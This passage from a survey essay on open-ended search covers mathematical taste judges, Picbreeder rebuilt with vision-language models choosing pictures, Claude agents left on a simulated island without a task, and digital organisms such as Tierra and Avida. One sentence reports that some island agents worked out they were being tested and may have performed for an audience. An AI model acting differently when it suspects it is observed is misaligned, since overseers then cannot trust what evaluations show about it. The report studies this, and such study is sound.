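Gangloff also asked whether the three kinds of selection reflect one taste or several. A single set of weights for all three ranked the main results with an AUROC of 0.758, while weights fitted to main results alone reached 0.783. The shared weights therefore kept 91% of the improvement over random ranking, which scores 0.5. They kept 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights rank theorems higher if they have a long proof relative to the statement, a deep chain of earlier results, and ideas from several subfields. Separate weights for each subfield didn't improve the rankings, but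 individual authors had small and consistent preferences.

This is strong evidence of agreement but not of objectivity, because the people who built Mathlib share much of their education and a canon, and may have learned to value the same things. Gangloff therefore applied the weights to Metamath, a library built by another community on a different logic. The Mathlib weights ranked Metamath's "100 theorems" list almost as well as Metamath's own weights did, at 0.769 against 0.778. But on theorems not named after a person, mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law, they scored 0.416, which is worse than chance. Metamath's contributors are also people doing present-day mathematics, so even the successful transfer doesn't show that the taste is independent of human culture.

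Two further tests are closer to the choices OMNI has to make. In one, a language model wrote dull variants of real theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and the task was to pick out the original. The judge chose correctly in 34% of groups, compared with 21% for random guessing. The features did no better once Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text. OMNI is meant to tell worthwhile tasks from trivial variations, and a judge that ranks theorems well across a whole library can still be poor at this.

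In the other test, which covered definitions, later use was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.677 compared with 0.549 for the judge. For theorems, how often later proofs used a result had added nothing to the prediction. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it lets them do afterwards, which isn't visible when it is first written down. A practice task may be more like a definition than a theorem, because much of its value lies in the skills it later makes possible. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use, and doing the same with tasks would mean keeping some that look boring.

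## Picbreeder, with people and then AI models choosing the pictures

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents they liked. It kept every picture they published, useful or not, and had no overall target. Kenneth Stanley and his students built it at the University of Central Florida, and its results helped persuade him and Joel Lehman that fixed objectives can hinder discovery. In 2026, researchers rebuilt the site with AI models choosing the pictures.

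### How visitors bred pictures

On Picbreeder, a visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). The program then showed 15 offspring with small mutations, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish a picture they were happy with, and anyone else could then *branch* it by breeding from a copy while the original stayed on the site.

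Each picture comes from a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture.

Branching helped because people usually tire of this kind of breeding after 10 to 20 generations. In one example, a landscape took 40 generations to breed from scratch, but a second landscape branched from it took only 14 more. Visitors also didn't have to agree. On an earlier site, the Living Image Project, everyone voted on one shared set of pictures, and the project completed only 25 generations in 14 months. By 2011, Picbreeder's visitors had published more than 7,000 pictures.

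The designers influenced the pictures by choosing which mathematical functions the networks could use. Sine waves produce repetition, for example, and bell curves produce symmetry. When Secretan and colleagues bred pictures by random selection, the results had some structure but didn't look like anything familiar. The faces and butterflies on the site depended on people's choices.

### The car and the skull

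According to Quanta Magazine (2019), Stanley was using Picbreeder in 2007 when an alien face turned into a race car. He had branched the face from another visitor's picture, intending to breed more aliens. "None of this theory would exist if I hadn't bred that car," he told his university's news site, UCF (2015). He also told UCF that the most impressive pictures were almost never what their breeders had set out to make. He and Lehman made this the theme of their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

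People tend to remember lucky surprises, so the story of the car is weak evidence by itself. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran a proper test in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, using six of the site's pictures as targets. They kept the same evolutionary algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the visitors with a program that favoured pictures resembling the target. They ran it 20 times per target, for up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation instead of the site's 15.

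| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these pictures because they liked them, but a program selecting for resemblance to a skull would have discarded them, just as goal-directed search discarded robots that started along the right route in Lehman and Stanley's maze. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make this worse, because it would penalise such ancestors more heavily.

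The experiment is good evidence that selecting for resemblance to a complicated picture is a poor way to find it. It is weaker evidence that searching without a target is efficient, because visitors had already found all six target pictures. Visitors reached the Skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 in all, while each failed run went through 4.5 million. But by 2011, visitors had gone through more than 140,000 generations, or about 2.1 million pictures, and most of those led to other images.

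Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the Skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible, even for a person. They argue that Picbreeder's real result is its steady supply of interesting pictures. That is a fair defence of the site, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular picture.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, did reproduce the Skull exactly with another method, gradient descent, which is the standard way of training neural networks. They first rearranged the original network into regular layers. The copy worked differently inside, however. Changing a single connection in the original could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the picture. The original would therefore be a better starting point for breeding more skulls.

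Kumar and colleagues suspect that training towards a fixed target causes this disorder. However, the two networks also came from different algorithms, so the target may not be the only cause.

### Models take over the choosing

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the visitors with *vision-language models*, which are language models that also accept images. They mainly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A session works as follows:

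1. The model sees up to 100 pictures from a shared archive, in equal groups of top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and randomly chosen pictures. It branches one of them or starts from random networks.
2. It sees 15 pictures and picks one or more as parents. It can also switch between colour and greyscale, and make the mutations larger or smaller.
3. The program breeds 15 new pictures, and step 2 repeats.
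4. At the 20th generation, the model chooses one picture to publish and gives it a title.

Once the archive has 100 pictures, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of them from 1 to 5 after every five publications. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions and so produced 2,000 pictures. The researchers ran each version six times with different random seeds and compared the results with an archive of 9,758 pictures that people published between 2008 and about 2016.

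They used three main measures of variety:

- *Visual coverage* uses an embedding of each picture. A program picks 100 pictures that are far apart and finds the smallest radius around them that takes in all the others. A larger radius means a more varied archive.
- *Semantic coverage* is the same calculation applied to one-sentence captions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes.
- *Tree balance* measures how evenly the pictures' family tree branches. It is low when most new pictures descend from a few favourites.

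| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| One default agent | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Pool of 1,000 prompted personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The default agent's archive was hardly more varied than one produced by random choice, but its pictures were easier to recognise. The agent scored 0.087 on a measure of how well an archive depicts 1,824 everyday objects, compared with 0.089 for people and 0.080 for random choice. Choosing at random automatically produces a balanced tree, so high tree balance isn't a sign of quality.

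### Foxes and soda cans

The default agent's archives often contained dozens of slight variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. It kept branching the same few pictures, which is also why its tree balance was low.

Human and model lineages that both ended in a car show the difference. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model stayed with cars once it had seen something like a car part. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), an interactive page by Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, gives the titles the model chose along its line, which include "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View", "Vintage Hood Ornament" and "Chrome Roadster".

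The design of the site probably makes this worse. Three of the five groups of pictures that the model sees before branching depend on earlier ratings or branching decisions, all made by copies of the same model, so forms that the model tends to choose keep coming back. People saw similar groups on the original site, but Stanley, in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, counted more than 1,000 users, and their tastes differed. One prolific visitor bred mostly plain shapes and straight lines, while others preferred insects or faces.

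The model's instructions may also have contributed. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, describes the agents as having no explicit definition of progress. But their instructions gave them the goal of evolving images resembling "familiar real-world objects" and set a target for the share of colour pictures in the archive. An agent with that goal has a reason to keep refining a good picture of a fox. So although the experiment had no target picture, it didn't quite test what a model does without a goal.

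With its default memory of one step, the agent reached a visual coverage of 0.614. With no memory, it often published duplicates, and coverage fell to 0.527. Earle and colleagues had expected more memory to help the agent notice that it was repeating itself, but remembering ten steps lowered coverage to 0.512. Several of the ten-step archives filled up with nearly photographic views of soda cans from above. In one run, every picture at the top of the ratings was a can lid with a perfect score of 5.

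The researchers suggest that the agent reinforces its own past choices when it has a long record of them. Coverage recovered when the agent could remember the whole session, but that version was also instructed to avoid redundant pictures, so memory may not have caused the recovery.

When a program made a quarter of the selections at random, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717, and the pictures stayed about as recognisable. More randomness made them harder to recognise. Even when every selection within a session was random, a few recognisable forms appeared, because the model still chose which published pictures to branch from.

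A newer model didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was especially prone to breeding mushrooms.

### A thousand personalities

To imitate a crowd of visitors, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 personality traits and added a random one to each session's instructions. One agent preferred pictures that "evoke the smell of campfire smoke", and another acted like a plumber looking for leaks.

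With only ten personalities, visual coverage fell slightly, apparently because each agent kept to its own part of the archive. One agent looking for terracotta red published a long series of nearly identical red rectangles. With 1,000 personalities, agents seldom found pictures that suited them and had to work with pictures others had left. Semantic coverage then reached 0.734, slightly above the human score of 0.730.

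That doesn't show that the agents matched people. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that the researchers couldn't interpret, and such patterns hardly appeared in the other versions. Some personalities called for such patterns, such as one drawn to the look of bad television reception. In other cases, the model may have followed its personality so closely that it interpreted a meaningless texture as campfire smoke.

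Such patterns can raise the coverage scores. Suppose four pictures have embeddings at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and the program picks two representatives, starting with the one at 0. It then picks the one at 11, and a radius of 1 around each representative covers all four pictures. If someone adds a meaningless pattern at 30, the program picks that instead of the one at 11, and the radius has to grow to 11 to cover every picture. With 100 representatives, one odd picture matters much less, but these archives contained hundreds of odd pictures.

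Semantic coverage can be misleading because it depends on captions. If Gemini describes one grey texture as smoke and another as feathers, the two count as different ideas even if a person would see only noise in both. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each picture several times to check whether the descriptions agree.

### Why the comparison needs human judges

The coverage measures are not an independent check on the pictures. As in OMNI-EPIC, a model partly judged its own work, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the pictures and wrote the captions. It could therefore make the same mistake in both tasks. The embedding models also learned from human data, and researchers had adjusted the one used for visual coverage to match human perception more closely. That model is therefore a reasonable guide to which ordinary pictures people would find different, but it is less reliable for strange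 textures.

Earle and colleagues also designed the measures to capture what they already thought was special about the human archive. Its higher scores are consistent with that impression but can't confirm it. There is only one human archive, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if another thousand people started from scratch.

The people and the models also worked under different conditions. People could stop whenever they liked, and half of their sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer. The researchers made every model session last 20 generations because the models otherwise published almost immediately. People could also browse the whole site and read the titles of other visitors' pictures.

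The evidence of repetition is stronger because it doesn't depend only on the embeddings. Anyone can see the soda cans, and the family tree shows how often the model returned to the same parents. But repetition alone doesn't show which archive is more interesting, so Earle and colleagues call for controlled studies in which people judge the pictures or use the site again, partly to find out whether their measures match what people value.

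A small experiment with virtual robots suggests what such a study might find. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, bred soft robots made of blocks by repeatedly asking which of two moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". A vision-language model chose in some runs and nine students chose in others, with three students for each word. On the same pairs of first-generation robots, the model and the students agreed 43% of the time for "adorably", 62% for "weirdly" and 56% for "solemnly", compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

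After 20 generations, the results were more alike than you would expect from those figures. Both the model and the students bred robots that spread out widely for "weirdly" and nearly square ones for "solemnly", but the students' solemn robots were solid, while the model's were often hollow. A slight shared preference may be enough to push two populations in the same direction over many choices, even when individual choices often differ.

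Each student bred only one population, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed with each other. For "weirdly", individual students' agreement with the model ranged from 43% to 77%. The students worked in Japanese and the model in English, which may have caused some of the disagreement. Most students found the repeated choices tiring, which is a practical reason to use a model.

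## Language-model agents left on an island without a task

The models in the rebuilt Picbreeder still had a task, which was to breed pictures and publish one at the end of every session. For *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), working at MIT, put agents running the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island, gave them no task, reward or measure of success, and recorded what they did for thirty hours.

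### Thirty hours on the island

The researchers started with Claude Code, a program in which a language model writes and runs commands to do software work. They connected it to a simulated body and named the result Eko. The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko reads a list of every object's name, position, shape and colour, since it has no camera, and acts through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

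Thirteen copies ran separately from the same starting point. Every hour, the software cleared the model's working context and reset the island to its starting state, so only a folder of files survived. One file was a diary of events, and another held knowledge such as routes and techniques. Language models tend to say they have finished and then wait for a reply, so an automatic message answered each time: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

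Agent 9 failed to reach the top of the Spire in its first hour but succeeded in its second by using the rock as a step. It then found that throwing the rock hard produced new cubes, and it spelled out EKO with the original 12 cubes and 19 new ones. After losing the ring in the sea, it built a heart as a memorial to the ring. Later it used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up blocks as bowling pins. From hour 15 on, it mostly laid out a different pattern on the ground each hour, including several constellations.

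The other agents had quite different histories. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, one of them only in the last hour. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform. In 25 consecutive sessions it made a figure on the ground, each time checking its list of earlier figures and choosing a subject that wasn't on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. This is close to novelty search with an archive, except that a language model decided which figures counted as different.

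### Classifying the activities

Cloos and colleagues watched replays of the runs and made a fixed list of activities in five categories: building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. Opus 4.7 then read the record of each hour, divided it into spans of at least five minutes and gave each span one label. Additional labels covered work on the files, resting and service failures.

The list is a fair way to compare agents, but it groups anything it doesn't name into a category such as "other sport". It therefore can't show whether an agent would keep finding new things to do, which open-endedness requires.

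To decide whether the agents were playing, the researchers looked for four signatures that they took from classic studies of play in people and animals:

- The agent follows rules it has no need to follow. Agent 1 put eight blocks around a monument and tried to circle it by hopping from block to block without touching the ground.
- It returns to an activity in a changed form. The same agent's game of throw and catch turned into several kinds of juggling over about twenty hours.
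- It treats things as something else. Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand where the hour hand would be.
- It pursues the activity for its own sake and holds its goals lightly, so it may change or drop them along the way.

For the last of these, the researchers point to agent 10's juggling. A program it had written recorded fifty rounds of catching and rethrowing two blocks in 2.4 seconds. A throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, and the agent worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. Although nothing on the island would have penalised it for keeping the record, the agent noted in its diary that the record was false, added a longer wait, and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

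A language model acting as judge found 495 episodes of play in the thirteen runs, or about 38 per agent. However, an episode needed only one of the four signatures, and choosing a new goal satisfied the first. The first episode in the catalogue is an agent deciding to climb the Spire. By that standard, almost any agent that sets its own goals and acts on them is playing. The clock and the hopping game would also meet a much stricter standard.

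### What the agents had learned

The researchers then gave the thirteen agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen identical agents whose memory files were blank.

| Goal | After thirty hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
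| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers, so building more requires the trick of throwing the rock. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this trick from agent 2's files, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals didn't change.

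Notes could also hurt an agent's performance. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any newcomer's. Agent 7 had written in its file that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. It built taller towers after the researchers removed this advice. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and had advised its future self not to waste time on climbing.

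The model's weights never changed, so anything the agents learned had to be stored in the files, and deleting notes showed which ones mattered. The researchers ran these deletion tests on only three agents they had selected, and all five repeats of each test used the same agent's notes.

A larger gap is that no comparison group spent thirty hours on the island under instructions, such as to explore it systematically and write down what worked. Those agents might have learned as much or more. The tests show that experience on the island was useful, but not whether playing was a better way to gain it than following instructions.

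### A throw the designers had not planned

A block thrown straight up from the ground can't reach the top of the Spire, even at full speed. Six of the thirteen agents discovered that it can if they throw it while jumping, and worked out why. The island's code gives a thrown object the velocity

v = s·d + 6u + 0.35b

where s is the speed of the throw (at most 10 metres per second), d is its direction, u points straight up and b is the velocity of the agent's body. A full-speed upward throw from a standing position starts at 16 metres per second. If the body is rising at 20, the throw starts at 23, and because height increases with the square of speed, the block rises about twice as far. If the body is falling at 20, the throw starts at 9 and the block rises about a third as far.

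Agent 1 came across the effect when a block went about six units higher than the agent had predicted. It guessed that the block inherited the body's motion, which implied that a throw on the way down would peak lower than a standing throw. It tried this, and the block peaked at 16.3, compared with 19.6 from a standing throw. When the researchers erased the technique from agent 1's files, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

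Cloos and colleagues hadn't known that their simulator allowed this. According to a footnote, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had added the rule while writing the island's code, although the researchers' description of the world didn't mention it. The idea that a thrown object keeps some of the thrower's motion is ordinary physics, which Opus 4.7 would have encountered in training. The agents' own contribution was to notice that it might apply on the island and to check.

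The agents were sometimes less careful. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, even though the island had no air.

### What people still supplied

The agents' starting instructions specified no activity, but they did describe a character. Each agent was given a file called SOUL.md, which read, "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and also described the agent as loving to explore and learn. Describing the agents this way came close to asking for the behavior the researchers then observed.

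They therefore ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter system prompt. These agents took up about the same range of activities, so the description of a curious character doesn't seem to explain the variety. The catalogue of play episodes leaves out these five runs, so the check covers only the range of activities.

The five agents also kept the memory files, which came with advice to mark each belief as verified or as a hypothesis, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that follows this advice will tend to run experiments, whether or not it has a curious character.

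The island also contained hints about what to do. The agents read a list of objects with names such as Peak and Spire, and the platforms, cubes and ring that the designer provided made climbing, stacking and throwing at a hoop the obvious things to try. Burda and colleagues, who trained curious agents on Atari games, suspected that the games' designers had guided the agents in a similar way.

The agents' behavior depended heavily on the model and its coding software. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents with GPT-5.5 in Codex and five with Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code, on the same island and with the same curious character. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the Codex agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The Codex agents spent more time tidying files or resting. Because each model ran in its own coding software,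 the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

These runs also weaken the broader claim, made in the press, that AI agents left to their own devices will invent games and build temples. Wright (2026) introduced the study that way in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*. This claim describes the Opus agents much better than the others.

*Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Norelli told MIT Technology Review the missing piece in AI was "a machine that can learn by itself", without demonstrations or rewards from an intelligent outsider. The agents on the island received neither. But Opus 4.7 had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is where the agents' knowledge of basketball and Cassiopeia came from.

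### Other agents without a task

An earlier experiment with self-directed agents went less well. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent a folder of files and a long-term memory, and told it to propose its own task whenever the user didn't supply one. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters.

The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. It made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for detecting square numbers, all standard beginners' exercises that are common in training data. It didn't look around its folder unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. If it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same one again. Users could steer it towards newer ideas, but it didn't save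 their advice, so the effect soon wore off.

Nachkov and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at choosing tasks because nobody has trained them to. As far as the study describes, Eko had no such training for the island either, yet it did much better. Its larger model probably helped. The setting may have helped too, since an agent on an island with a spire will readily think of climbing it, much as an agent given a folder of code will think of programming exercises.

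The prompt's motivational wording had a large effect in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Twenty agents start on a grid where they must find food to survive, and they die of old age after at most 100 steps. They can reproduce, send messages and leave notes that later agents can read and revise. The researchers varied how much motivation the prompt supplied and ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

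| Motivation in the prompt | Average survival of the population | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the rules of the world | 1,590 steps | 2.33 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 steps | 5.31 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 steps | 9.62 |

Populations prompted to be creative lasted barely longer than one lifetime. Their members wrote a great deal, foraged little and had almost no offspring. An AI judge rated 0.40% of their notes as moderately or highly novel, the same share as under minimal guidance.

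In *TerraLingua*, removing the motivation more than halved the number of notes per agent, whereas removing Eko's character file made no clear difference to its activities. These results don't contradict each other, because *TerraLingua* used a different, smaller model, its agents had to eat, and it counted notes rather than activities. But it is risky to assume that a motivational prompt has no effect just because it made no clear difference for one model on one island. Even the *TerraLingua* version without the motivation gave every agent a set of personality traits.

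### Imitated play, or an interest of its own?

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents like these lack intrinsic motivation because they respond only to external inputs. Intrinsic motivation, for them, is an interest in the activity itself, as when someone picks a problem because they enjoy it. They regard a computed curiosity reward, such as one for prediction errors, as an approximate, synthetic version of this interest. In their view, a language-model agent just produces a likely continuation of its prompt. On the island, this would mean that Eko writes and does what a curious castaway in a human story would do.

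Several details fit that reading. The games and pictures were familiar. The agents frequently stopped until the automatic message told them to continue. In trials without the hourly resets, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. In early runs with fewer restrictions, some agents also worked out that they were the subjects of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing, so they may have been performing for an audience.

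Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new to the model and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This rules out the idea that Eko merely replayed its training data, but not imitation in general, since an actor who spent a month playing a bored castaway on a real island would also learn which rocks are climbable.

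Familiar content is only weak evidence that the agents lack interest in what they do. Children also copy games such as shop and football from other people, and nobody concludes that they have no interest in playing. The agents' need for a prompt isn't conclusive either, because developers train these models to finish a job and hand the conversation back.

Part of the disagreement is about consciousness. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that an agent should experience its intrinsically motivated actions as its own, and no record of its behaviour could establish that it does. Cloos and colleagues don't claim that Eko has this experience, and they leave open whether it enjoys anything. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether the agent has preferences among activities that stay the same when its instructions, and the stories they suggest, change.

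One test would be to describe the agent as lazy and happy to sit still. The researchers only removed the curious character, which took away encouragement to play but didn't discourage it. If the agent described as lazy sat still, the earlier play would look like obedience to a role. If it soon began climbing and building anyway, the inclination would more plausibly belong to the model.

Researchers could also remove the cues from the island, for example by renaming the Spire "object 7". The agents could then find two unfamiliar devices with equally dull names, one that responds to practice and one that responds at random. An agent with an interest in learning should work at the first until it has mastered it and give up on the second. A model that was only following a familiar story would be unlikely to treat them differently. Researchers could then require a tedious task, such as an hour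 of sorting, for access to the preferred device, and see whether agents still did it when the offer was worded differently.

Behaviour alone may not show whether a model is curious or only imitating a curious character, because a good imitation would also have consistent preferences. Researchers could also look for a signal inside the model that predicts which activity it will take up next, and check whether changing that signal changes the choice. The most direct test of imitation would be to train a model on text without any accounts of play, but play appears in so much human writing that too little text might remain.

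## Digital organisms selected only by survival

The agents on the island had no task, but they ran on a language model that had learned from human writing. Natural evolution produced animals that explore and play without being given a task, a score or human writing. Researchers in *artificial life*, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, have tried to repeat this with *digital organisms*, programs that copy themselves and compete for a computer's time and memory. If survival and reproduction were enough to produce interesting behaviour, nobody would have to write an objective.

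### Two meanings of fitness

In the maze experiments, fitness was a score, and software copied the high scorers. In nature, organisms reproduce by themselves, without being scored. An organism's fitness is the number of surviving descendants it leaves, which a biologist can count only afterwards.

If one digital organism needs 839 processor steps to copy itself, another needs 146, and both get equal processor time, the second makes five copies before the first makes one. Its descendants soon fill the memory, although nothing in the software rewards speed. Minimal criterion coevolution lies between this kind of selection and selection by a fitness score, because individuals only have to meet a minimum standard, but software still tests them and makes the copies.

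In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that digital organisms must copy themselves. Otherwise the simulator's author has to decide in advance what gets copied, and "such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection". Organisms that copy themselves can discover ways to exploit one another, and each discovery changes what it takes to survive.

### Tierra and its parasites

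Thomas Ray, an ecologist, built a simulated computer called Tierra to try this out. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes how it works:

1. The memory, or "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray placed in it one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the *ancestor*, which could do nothing but copy itself.
2. Each program gets short turns on a processor. It can write only to its own block of memory and to a block it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code.
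3. The system flips random bits in the soup and introduces occasional copying errors, so some offspring differ from their parents.
4. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the *reaper* starts deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward, so the old and the faulty tend to go first.

Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions. Short patterns mark the parts of the ancestor's code, and a single mutation can change the copying routine's pattern into the one that marks the program's end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, which lack the copying routine. These parasites can't reproduce alone, but they may find and run a neighbour's copying routine. If they crowd out their hosts, they find no routine to run, make errors and move up the reaper's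 queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

An arms race followed over about a billion executed instructions. Programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. *Hyper-parasites* then evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite took over its processor and used it to copy itself, which drove the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites' successors could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, and cheats of 27 instructions exploited this dependence.

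Parasites also kept the soup varied. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host, and only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

The programs also became more efficient. The ancestor took 839 steps to copy itself the first time, while the smallest descendant, with 22 instructions, took 146. A program from a longer run copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique that human programmers also use.

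Ray describes the organisms as inventing their own fitness functions. The arms race supports this description, because each new way of exploiting other organisms created a problem that Ray hadn't designed, although all of these problems were about how to get copied.

### Where Tierra stalled

When Tierra favoured small programs, each run reached a minimum size, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions, and stayed there however long it continued. In runs that favoured no particular size, the dominant programs jumped from about 80 instructions to between 400 and 800, and Ray never saw them leave that range.

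Programs can grow longer without becoming more complex. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms by estimating how many different programs would behave the same way. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be replaced by any others without changing its behaviour, its complexity is the remaining 60. In a run of six billion instructions, programs grew to more than 500 instructions, but complexity didn't rise. The ancestor scored about 70, while a program of 397 instructions that appeared late in the run scored about 34.

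Standish allows that real complexity might need a longer run. The usual explanation for limited complexity is that the organisms quickly adapt to a simple environment and run out of new things to do in it. *Digital Genesis* (2015) reports that many such systems settle down after an early burst of activity, and recommends modelling energy and matter more carefully. *Creativity in Evolution* similarly criticises designers for focusing mostly on how individuals reproduce and saying little about how to build their surroundings.

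### Avida and the hardest function

In Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, organisms copy themselves and get extra processor time if they perform logic functions that the designers have chosen. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability can evolve.

The organisms read strings of 32 ones and zeros and output new strings. The researchers rewarded organisms for performing any of nine logic functions on these strings. Each of the two simplest doubled an organism's processor time, and the hardest, called EQU for "equals", multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions performs any logic, and EQU requires at least five uses of it in the right combination. The rewards multiply together, so an organism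 that performs all nine functions gets about 34 million times the processor time of an equally long one that performs none.

Every population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but couldn't perform any of the functions.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

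The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried about 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. An organism that had half of what EQU needs gained nothing from it, so selection didn't preserve that half.

No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU, although the parent of the first EQU organism always performed at least four of them. Harmful mutations could also be steps toward EQU. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation. A rule that kept only improvements would have blocked this route to EQU.

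Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment toward success by rewarding the simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer for biology, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants survival to replace written objectives, because people chose the steps in Avida and set the reward for each, while nobody arranged for the intermediate steps in nature to be useful.

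### Self-copying programs from random code

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes, whereas Tierra and Avida started with an ancestor that a person had written. Its soup holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a very simple language called BFF. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or form loops. The software repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result and cuts it in half again. A program can overwrite itself and its partner, so it reproduces if it happens to copy its own bytes over its partner's. The software doesn't score programs, and it never creates or deletes one.

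Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Only three runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, so the initial random bytes rarely explain the takeovers. Without mutation, self-copiers still took over in about half of the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including two members of the earlier team, tested that conclusion in *BFF*. The 2024 study could detect self-copiers only once they had spread. The new study tests each program directly by running it beside random bytes for five generations, in several separate trials, and checking how much of it survives. The table shows how many programs they tested, on average, before finding the first self-copier.

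| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Running programs on each other | 5,000,000 |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as frequent as those the running soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

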